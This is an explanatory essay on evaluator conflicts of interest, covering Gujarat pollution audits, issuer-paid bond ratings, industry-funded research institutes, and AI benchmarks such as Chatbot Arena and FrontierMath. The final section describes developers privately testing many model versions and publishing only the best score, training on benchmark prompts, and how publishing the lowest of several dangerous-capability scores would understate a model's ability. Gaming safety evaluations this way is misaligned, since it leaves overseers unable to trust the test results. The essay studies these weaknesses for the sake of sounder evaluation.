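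Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors who invent readings know they are doing so. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the fictional company's agents believed their own biased estimates, and a bonus for accuracy didn't correct the bias. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that better incentives reduce fraud by paid auditors, but weaker evidence about how to reduce bias that auditors don't notice.

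### Why back-checks were possible

Pollution is a physical quantity that a second team can measure again. The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same pipe or chimney, using the same equipment and standard procedures. Half of the back-checks under the new system took place within ten days of the audit. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove an auditor lied. But differences between honest readings should go in both directions and roughly cancel out over hundreds of readings.

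AI evaluators could use back-checks for tests with a fixed scoring rule. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's hacking tasks on the same version of the model and compare the scores. The developer would need to keep that version available, and the team would need enough runs to average out variation in the model's performance. Back-checks would be much harder when evaluators judge whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, because two evaluators may reasonably disagree.

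Repeating a test also repeats the faults in its design, such as a time limit that cuts off a model's slower solutions. This was less of a problem in Gujarat, where the rules fixed which pollutants to measure and what counted as a violation. The plant and its auditor had little control over the design, so most of the cheating had to involve false readings, which back-checks could catch. Some proposals for AI evaluators also include random assignment and central payment, but an AI developer usually has more influence over the test's design than a Gujarat plant did.

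### From the experiment to national rules

The regulator adopted much of the new system. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015 with random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL describes software, introduced in March 2015, that assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed amount for the audit. The regulator was still using random assignment in April 2020, according to an order reproduced in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

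India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits government bodies, still found problems when it reviewed the audit reports on 26 plants for 2017–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air samples and data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports estimated the plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board hadn't asked the auditors for the missing figures, and it kept the reports from the public.

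CAG doesn't give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may not have favoured the plants. Its sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment. The review suggests that random assignment can't make up for a regulator that neglects the reports, but it doesn't show that the reform failed. The board was also short of staff. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

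Other Indian regulators have adopted only parts of the system. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), in eastern India, exempted a middle category of polluting plants from routine inspections if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board picked at random. The exemption reduces the board's workload but also removes independent measurements that could expose a dishonest auditor.

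In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules. They require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit. But another clause allows auditors to accept audits assigned by the company itself, and the rules don't specify how this fits with random assignment. They also leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest when a company pays its auditor. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include back-checks.

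In June 2026 the environment minister said that companies with environmental permits must now submit an audit, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The national system will assign auditors at random, but it will lack two of the other measures used in the Gujarat experiment, central payment and back-checks, unless the guidelines add them.

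## Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

The Gujarat experiment changed other parts of the audit system as well as who paid the auditors, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid. The US bond market comes closer to doing so. In the 1970s the two main rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), switched from charging investors for ratings to charging the companies they rated, and they did so four years apart.

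A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or government, called the issuer. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to repay, given in letters, with AAA the highest. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those below are speculative, or "junk". According to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), many pension funds and other investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and some rules require investors to hold more capital against lower-rated ones. A higher rating therefore lets the issuer borrow more cheaply. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that ratings could have this effect even if they gave investors no new information, because the rules alone would change what investors buy.

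According to a Mercatus Center history, John Moody established the "investor pays" model in 1909, and rating agencies moved to "issuer pays" in the early 1970s. One explanation, in slides from a Competition Policy International webinar, is that the agencies feared photocopiers would let investors share ratings without paying. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that charging investors is efficient if agencies can stop this free-riding, but otherwise leads to too little rating work.

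### Same bonds, different payers

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this difference in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, which compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
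|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

The gap between S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds closed. If S&P's ratings had risen because companies became safer, Moody's would have risen too, and the gap would have remained. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. They estimate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

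S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, either because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or because its credit was weaker and it had more to gain. This makes it less likely that S&P adopted a more generous method in 1974, since a new method should have raised other ratings as well. Still, the result comes from one agency's switch half a century ago. Issuers were also already paying Moody's, the benchmark, so the comparison can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

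*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same rise differently. Issuers who sign a contract with an agency may give it more private information. The study found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits later. Both studies could be right, since issuers may have provided useful information and also pushed for higher ratings. Similarly, an AI developer may give an evaluator better access in return for influence over the report. Higher ratings after a change of payer are therefore strong evidence that payment affects ratings, but they don't show that every increase was a mistake.

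### Rating shopping

Even if payment doesn't influence any agency, an issuer can bias the published rating by asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the best. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained how this practice, called rating shopping, works in a column for CEPR, a European research network.

Suppose a bond deserves a score of 10, where higher means safer. Three agencies independently give it 9, 10 or 11 with equal probability, so each is right on average. If the issuer publishes only the highest score, readers see an 11 whenever at least one agency gives it, which has probability 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27. They see a 9 only when all three agencies give it, which has probability 1/27, and a 10 in the remaining 7/27 of cases. The average published score is 10 + (19 − 1)/27, or about 10.7.

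The bias grows with the disagreement between agencies. If their scores were 7, 10 or 13, the average published score would be 12. If they always agreed, shopping would have no effect on the published score. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that this explains why shopping could cause little trouble for decades and then become a serious problem. Agencies largely agree about simple bonds, so issuers publish every rating to reassure buyers. Agencies disagree more about structured finance products, which are bonds built from pools of mortgages or other loans. Beyond a certain level of complexity, issuers benefit from hiding the lower ratings.

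Complex products defaulted more often than ordinary corporate bonds with the same rating. That fits the shopping theory, but it would also happen if all the agencies had made the same honest mistake, such as underestimating how many mortgages would default together. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that such errors probably played some part.

Ratings shopping can't easily explain the rise in S&P's ratings in 1974, because Jiang and colleagues compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that shopping and pressure from paying clients can each bias ratings, so removing one is unlikely to solve the problem. An AI developer could likewise shop among evaluators or among its own private test runs.

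### Analysts who join the companies they rated

Pressure can also come from an analyst's hopes for a better job. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left agencies to work for firms they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving. These ratings also became less informative about credit quality. The same analysts did not inflate ratings for the other firms they covered, so general leniency does not explain the inflation.

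Investment banks may hire rating analysts as a reward for favours or for their skill. *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a post by the economist Elisabeth Kempf on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the prospect of a job encourages leniency in the first case and accuracy in the second. Kempf's paper *The job rating game* (2020) linked analysts' careers to their ratings of structured products and found that investment banks more often hired the accurate analysts. On average, analysts who moved from Moody's to a bank had rated that bank's products no less accurately than other products. But ProMarket reports that their ratings of the bank's products became less accurate during their last year at Moody's, which it notes is consistent with a trade of favours.

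Both studies found the problem shortly before the analyst left. A cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former staff from working for a company they evaluated, would target that problem by delaying any job given in return for a favour. Neither study tested one. If Kempf is right about hiring, a long ban would also weaken an incentive to do accurate work. Taking analysts off a client's ratings once they start discussing a job would weaken that incentive less, but would not prevent earlier leniency meant to attract an offer.

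In the US, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires rating agencies to report when analysts move to companies they helped rate, and to check those analysts' earlier ratings for signs of a conflict. These reviews can correct a bad rating only after investors have relied on it, but Cornaggia and colleagues were able to use the disclosures to find analysts who had changed jobs. A public record of staff moves between AI evaluators and developers would allow similar research. It could also include moves from developer to evaluator, which neither rating study covers.

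### When reputation keeps raters honest

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation protects investors. Investors pay attention to ratings only if they trust them, so an agency that inflates a rating for one fee risks losing many future fees. In June 2007, a stock analyst reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues" (quoted in Becker and Milbourn).

Whether the threat of exposure deters an agency from inflating ratings depends on how much business the client brings, how likely investors are to notice, and how much profit the agency would then lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure would cost an agency $200 million and that inflating one client's ratings carries a 2% chance of exposure. The expected cost is $4 million, so the agency would gain by inflating ratings for a bank that pays $10 million in fees, but not for a manufacturer that pays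 $100,000. If a new competitor halves the agency's future profits, the expected cost drops to $2 million because the agency has half as much to lose.

The Competition Policy International slides give two reasons why "issuer pays" caused little trouble from 1970 to 1999. The agencies cared about their long-run reputations, and they had thousands of corporate and government issuers as clients, so losing one mattered little. That account is plausible but slightly too generous, because S&P's ratings rose as soon as issuers began to pay. Reputation seems to have limited the bias without preventing it. In structured finance, by contrast, a few banks brought the agencies much of their business, and investors had little history to check the ratings against.

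Becker and Milbourn tested what happens when competition reduces the value of a reputation. Fitch, a smaller agency, issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond prices less closely.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. If 1% of investment-grade firms defaulted in both cases, about 8% of speculative-grade firms would default in the first and about 2% in the second.

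Becker and Milbourn found that accounting data predicted default just as well when Fitch's share was high, which suggests that Fitch had not grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Rating shopping is also an unlikely explanation, since S&P and Moody's already rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did.

The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also used Fitch's market share, but found no link between that share and rating levels after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. It is therefore unclear whether competition inflated corporate ratings. There is little sign that it improved them, although policymakers had hoped it would.

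AI evaluators have few potential customers among developers, so their reputations will probably protect readers less well than rating agencies' reputations protected investors in the corporate bond market.

### Disclosure, revenue limits and rotation

A congressional investigation concluded that the issuer-pays model had led rating agencies to give overly rosy ratings to subprime mortgage products before the 2008 crisis, even though everyone in the bond market could know that issuers paid. Carrier Management (2013) reports that the agencies disagreed and said they could easily manage any conflict. Disclosure can help investors who do their own analysis, because they can discount a rating they distrust. It does less for a pension fund whose rules depend on the rating itself, since BBB− counts as investment grade whoever paid for it. Disclosing who paid for an AI evaluation likewise does less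 for a safety policy that relies on whether a model's test score crosses a threshold.

Limiting how much an agency earns from any one client directly reduces its incentive to please that client. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, bars agencies from rating a client that provides 10% or more of their yearly revenue. In March 2026 it refused a temporary exemption to Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). An AI evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least 11 clients to stay under such a limit. Only six companies signed the September accord on external auditors, so the evaluator would need other income.

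If investors paid for ratings again, this would remove the issuer's influence but introduce the investors' own interests. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade corporate bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high ratings on high-yield bonds so that they can earn more without holding the extra capital that rules require for riskier bonds.

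Rotation would force issuers to change agencies after a set number of years. The case for it rests partly on *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011), which found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often. The advantage was larger among firms with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors demanded a discount on these firms' bonds, which suggests they partly recognized that the ratings were too high. But Mählmann didn't test rotation, and long relationships may look lenient only because firms with good ratings stay with their agency while those with bad ratings leave.

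Gujarat's pollution audits are better evidence of what rotation does by itself. The ordinary system already limited auditors to three years with a plant, yet they still reported most violations as compliant. The limit may have prevented worse reporting, but it applied to every plant, so there is no comparison group. Rotation clearly wasn't enough, though, while each plant could choose its next auditor. Forced changes also give a client more chances to shop for a lenient evaluator, and each new evaluator has to learn the client's systems from scratch.

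### A public board to assign raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured products from choosing their own rating agencies. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board to divide the rating work among agencies, Barr (2010) reported in *No Franken-scare for Moody's*. A month later, House and Senate negotiators replaced the amendment with a study, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Reg Reform Conferees Favor Credit Rating Agencies By Striking Franken Amendment* (2010).

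The final law gave the SEC two years to report on the idea. The SEC then had to create an assignment system only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could decide not to create one. The law covered only a product's initial ratings, so an issuer that disliked its assigned rating might still have been able to buy another.

The study had to consider how to set the agencies' fees, whether assignment raised constitutional problems, and whether it would create moral hazard, for example by leading investors to treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement and do less checking of their own. The SEC staff's December 2012 report described three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and new ways of paying agencies for accuracy. It recommended a roundtable as the next step, according to the law firm Orrick. Supporters and critics met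 at the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) that May, but the SEC did not go on to adopt an assignment system. In 2022, members of Congress were still trying to create a board, through the House Financial Services Committee's draft *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022).

The proposal therefore failed politically before anyone could test it on bonds. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason to think it might have helped, but the researchers there had more audit firms than they needed and could remeasure pollution within days. According to the SEC's request for comment in the Federal Register (2011), three agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings. A default may also take years to expose a bad rating. A board could have stopped issuers from choosing the most lenient of the three agencies, but if all three had underestimated how many mortgages would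 fail together, the ratings would still have been too high whichever agency the board assigned.

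## Two research institutes funded by industry

The US Congress never tried out a public board to assign rating agencies, but two American research institutes have acted as intermediaries between an industry and the scientists it paid. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) funds research on air pollution with money pooled from vehicle makers and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Center for Indoor Air Research funded research on indoor air, including second-hand tobacco smoke, with money pooled from tobacco companies. HEI confirmed findings that industry groups had disputed, whereas the Center helped its sponsors play down the harm from smoking.

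### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977, US law began to require vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) says that the companies and the EPA distrusted each other and produced "dueling, defensive science" that advanced nobody's understanding. Greenbaum was president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which opened in 1980 after the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better arrangement.

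For most of its history, HEI has received about half its core funding from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the board of directors. The board appoints two committees of scientists without needing the sponsors' approval.

The Research Committee invites proposals, selects studies by competition and oversees the work until the researchers submit their final report. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, then writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the study found. Researchers can also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, so neither they nor a sponsor can quietly drop an unwelcome result.

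Sponsors influence which questions HEI studies. They help set priorities for its five-year research plan and can comment on draft calls for proposals. But HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from serving on either committee, applying for grants or taking part in decisions on who gets one.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993, Harvard's Six Cities study reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six US cities than in the least polluted. A much larger study by the American Cancer Society found a similar pattern two years later. The EPA relied partly on these studies in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across). Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted outsiders to check the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

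The EPA urged Harvard to find a way to share the data, and in April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include its study. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose the researchers. HEI's board appointed an expert panel that included nobody from the original studies. Thirteen research teams applied. The panel considered whether applicants had done advocacy research on the new limits, worked closely with the original researchers or helped write the EPA's review of the evidence. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

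Krewski's team received the original data under a written agreement to keep it on secure computers, share it with nobody without the original researchers' consent, and return or dispose of it afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments alongside the results, but took no part in the analysis. Experts from industry, government, universities and other organisations commented on the plan beforehand. Neither the EPA nor the companies that fund HEI reviewed the finished report before publication.

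The agreement kept the participants' data confidential but let HEI publish all the methods and results. A similar agreement could protect sensitive information about an AI model without giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the study | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Gap in fine particles between the cleanest and dirtiest city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
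| Extra mortality in the dirtiest city, original result | 26% | 17% |
| Extra mortality in the dirtiest city, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

An audit of the records found a few errors, which made little difference. The team then analysed the data in other ways. Adding physical activity, marital status and other omitted factors did not materially change the results.

When the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the link between particles and deaths shrank substantially but remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, adjusting for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for similarities between neighbouring cities weakened the link. The team concluded that several pollutants might contribute to the deaths.

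The two studies' estimates of the effect also still differed widely after the reanalysis. If mortality rises by a constant percentage with each extra microgram, the reanalysed figures imply about 14% more deaths for every 10 micrograms in the Six Cities study (1.28^(10/18.6) ≈ 1.14) and about 7% in the other.

HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the reanalysis as a landmark that strengthened the science behind the limits. Some critics of the limits were unconvinced. A Fox News column titled *The EPA's Secret Science* complained that the researchers had ignored diet and genetics, and that adding the exercise data had cut the risk estimates by almost 30%. That would lower an 18% increase in mortality to about 13%, so the columnist and HEI may simply have disagreed about what counts as a material change. The column also argued that the exercise data were unreliable, because people who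 exercised heavily died at the same rate as those who didn't exercise. This is a fair objection, since a new analysis can't repair badly collected data.

Scientists also kept arguing about the statistics. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012), a later follow-up of the Six Cities participants, lists objections that the usual models might not control properly for other risks and that few observations came from places with air as clean as current limits require. The follow-up again linked fine particles to higher mortality.

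Vehicle makers kept funding HEI after the reanalysis, and its 2025 list of sponsors includes 19 makers of vehicles or engines. This suggests that a research body can survive publishing results its sponsors dislike, although other industries also emit fine particles and may have had more to lose from the limits.

### Criticism of the Health Effects Institute

HEI's structure separates its reviews from its sponsors less fully in practice than on paper. *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, its public description of how it works, says that sponsors have no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating research. But its conflict-of-interest policy allows sponsors' employees with the right expertise to join site visits and review special reports. In 2025, HEI thanked reviewers from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, both of which it lists as financial supporters, for their help with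 its energy programme. HEI does disclose these names.

EPA funding for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry's contribution to HEI stayed at $5.3 million. The EPA remained HEI's largest funder overall because it also paid $5.1 million for separate energy research in the later year. The EPA's core support has also fallen over a longer period, from $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018), to $15 million for 2025–2030, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards.

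Even an equal split protects against bias only if the funders want different things. In 1997 the EPA had already based its limits on the two disputed studies, so it had an interest in seeing them confirmed. The EPA's new grant to HEI lists clean air among its goals, but also energy dominance and protecting American car industry jobs. These administrative labels show that a government funder can share some of an industry's aims, though not that the EPA has influenced any study.

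GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an early review by Congress's auditors, found that both the EPA and industry considered HEI's work credible and objective. However, HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects, with reports on another 28 expected that year. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy. GAO recommended that HEI and the EPA discuss more which projects to fund. This could make the research more useful, but it would also give one of the sponsors more influence over what HEI studied.

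### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Its stated mission was to fund objective, high-quality research, and scientists reviewed many of the proposals before it awarded any money. But tobacco executives could also fund "special-reviewed" projects without this review. These projects were more likely than the others to deal with second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The Center could therefore cite its scientific review even though executives chose much of the research that mattered most to the companies.

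A sponsor can benefit from choosing a study's topic, even if the research is sound, because the topic can draw attention away from the sponsor's product. During the 1990s, Philip Morris argued that damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking could explain children's breathing problems. The Center followed the same strategy by funding asthma research that played down second-hand smoke, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*.

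Tobacco companies also shaped the design of studies. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke that R.J. Reynolds helped design and carry out. The published articles didn't clearly disclose the company's role. The study was meant to prevent restrictions on smoking at work. It combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home.

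Suppose, with invented numbers, that people breathe 8 units of smoke in smokers' homes, 10 in workplaces that allow smoking and 1 in workplaces that restrict it. If half of all workplaces restrict smoking, the average workplace has 5.5 units. Work then looks safer than home, even though workplaces that allow smoking are the smokiest. When analysed differently, the 16 Cities data showed substantial exposure at work and supported the case for smoke-free workplaces.

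A 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and US states required the Center and two other industry bodies to close. In 2006 a court barred the companies from recreating them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. Between those dates, Philip Morris set up a new research programme that used peer review but gave the company "final approval", according to a university president quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts*. The president stopped a scientist at the university from applying. Peer review offers limited protection if the sponsor can overrule the reviewers.

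### Tobacco ties and conclusions about passive smoking

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that the articles by authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely than the others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

The 88 is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it was. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco ties, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Authors with ties reached that conclusion about seven times as often. Their odds of reaching it were 29 to 2, compared with 10 to 65 for the other reviews, a ratio of about 94. This fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality, peer review, topic and year. The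 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 477, mainly because only two reviews by authors with ties reached a different conclusion.

The gap is still very large, and differences in article quality didn't explain it. But Barnes and Bero couldn't assign tobacco funding at random, so the companies may have recruited scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. The same problem affects comparisons of expert witnesses in real trials. Funding was undisclosed in three quarters of the reviews, so most readers couldn't allow for it.

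Some evidence suggests that tobacco money also affected authors after companies had hired them. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines an industry-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. It argues that letting academics approve the final text isn't enough protection, because the industry funds such work to spread messages that suit it.

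### Which differences could explain the outcomes

Nobody has measured how much pooled funding reduces bias. HEI and the Center differed in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one rule. Their sponsors also faced different threats. Vehicle makers could respond to bad news about pollution by selling cleaner vehicles, but evidence that smoke harms bystanders threatened the tobacco industry's main product.

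The evidence about the two bodies is also uneven. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, but researchers have no comparable access to internal documents in most other industries, according to a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. Much of what is known about HEI comes from HEI itself. Its record may look cleaner partly because nobody has searched its sponsors' files in the same way.

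The most obvious difference is that HEI also receives public funding. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) suggests that bodies like HEI stay stable because they answer to opposing authorities. If HEI favoured industry, it would risk losing the EPA's money, and if it favoured the EPA, it would risk losing industry's. The report explores this idea but does not test it. The Center had no funder with opposing interests, since tobacco companies competed for customers but all benefited from doubt about second-hand smoke. Proposals to pool funding for AI evaluators face the same problem if all the money comes from developers, who compete with one another but may all prefer lenient tests.

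Control of the agenda probably mattered as well. HEI's sponsors can suggest topics, but its scientists decide which studies to fund, while tobacco executives could choose some of the Center's projects themselves. Those projects produced results more favourable to the industry than the ones that went through scientific review. This comparison is more informative than the one between the two institutes because both groups of projects had the same sponsors. But it can't show that executives changed the result of any particular study, because they may have picked topics or researchers likely to give them the answer they wanted.

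HEI's duty to publish also guards against selective reporting better than a freedom to publish does. Researchers who are free to publish can leave out a disappointing result to keep a sponsor happy, but HEI's researchers have to report all their analyses. The duty applies only to studies that HEI has funded, so it doesn't show which questions went unstudied.

Finally, HEI's reviewers have little reason to defend a study, because they neither chose nor supervised it. Later tobacco-funded work shows why an intermediary needs this kind of check. Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which paid for reviews of research on nicotine products. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that several of these reviews relied on industry-funded studies without saying so. One didn't list the studies it included, so readers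 couldn't tell how much of its evidence came from the industry.

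## AI benchmarks run with developer funding or early access

AI developers who test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, don't have to report every result, unlike researchers funded by the Health Effects Institute. Some developers have privately tested many versions of a model before publishing one score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had many of the answers before it announced its model's score.

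Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks but low scores on most safety tests, so some lessons from the benchmarks apply in reverse to safety testing.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, under which a chatbot of strength a should beat one of strength b with probability a / (a + b).

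In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and ten from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Meta ran its tests just before releasing its Llama 4 models. The version it made public took second place, according to the paper's conference abstract.

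The model Meta had ranked on the site wasn't the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters.

Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models in the ranking. They began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. The operator, now called Arena, replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It did not dispute the number of Meta's versions.

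### How much the best of ten gains

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena without telling its operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which of two noisy scores to publish can report the higher one.

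Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions whose true score is 1,300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. (The intervals in the Cohere test imply a standard error of about 11.) Any one version has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,315. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so about half the time the best score is at least 15 points too high. The average excess is also about 15 points, because the highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score.

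| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

The excess depends only on the standard error and the number of versions, so a reader who knows both can subtract it. If one developer publishes 1,310 after testing ten versions and another publishes 1,300 after testing one, the first model's true score is probably about 1,295, which is lower than the second model's. A reader who didn't know how many versions were tested would wrongly rank the first model higher, just as a reader who doesn't know how many drug trials went unpublished can misjudge a drug.

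If some versions really were better than others, part of the winner's lead would be genuine, and subtracting the full 15 points would overcorrect. Singh and colleagues therefore want Arena to publish every version's score and to limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time.

They are less clear about the size of the effect. In one place they report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, which can't both be right. Arena said the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives the same result if the standard error is about five points. Arena's estimate is more plausible if the gain comes only from luck, but models are so closely packed that even 11 points can move one up several places.

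Real differences between versions can add to the gain. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Arena argues that finding the better version is a legitimate use of the site, which is true if the public also gets that version.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer would benefit from publishing the lowest of ten scores, which would understate the model's ability by the same 15 points. Outsiders would also find this selective reporting harder to detect, because few of them can test a model without its safeguards.

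### Training on the test's own questions

Developers also get data from Chatbot Arena, because they can see the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Developers got extra prompts by testing private versions, and the site also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

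To test whether training on Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. Another AI model then judged the copies against a Meta model on 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
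| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any improvement in general knowledge. Arena objected that an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts can't represent live votes. This limits what the experiment can show about the ranking itself, though the fixed prompts were not so different from live ones, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The experiment doesn't show that any developer trained its models this way.

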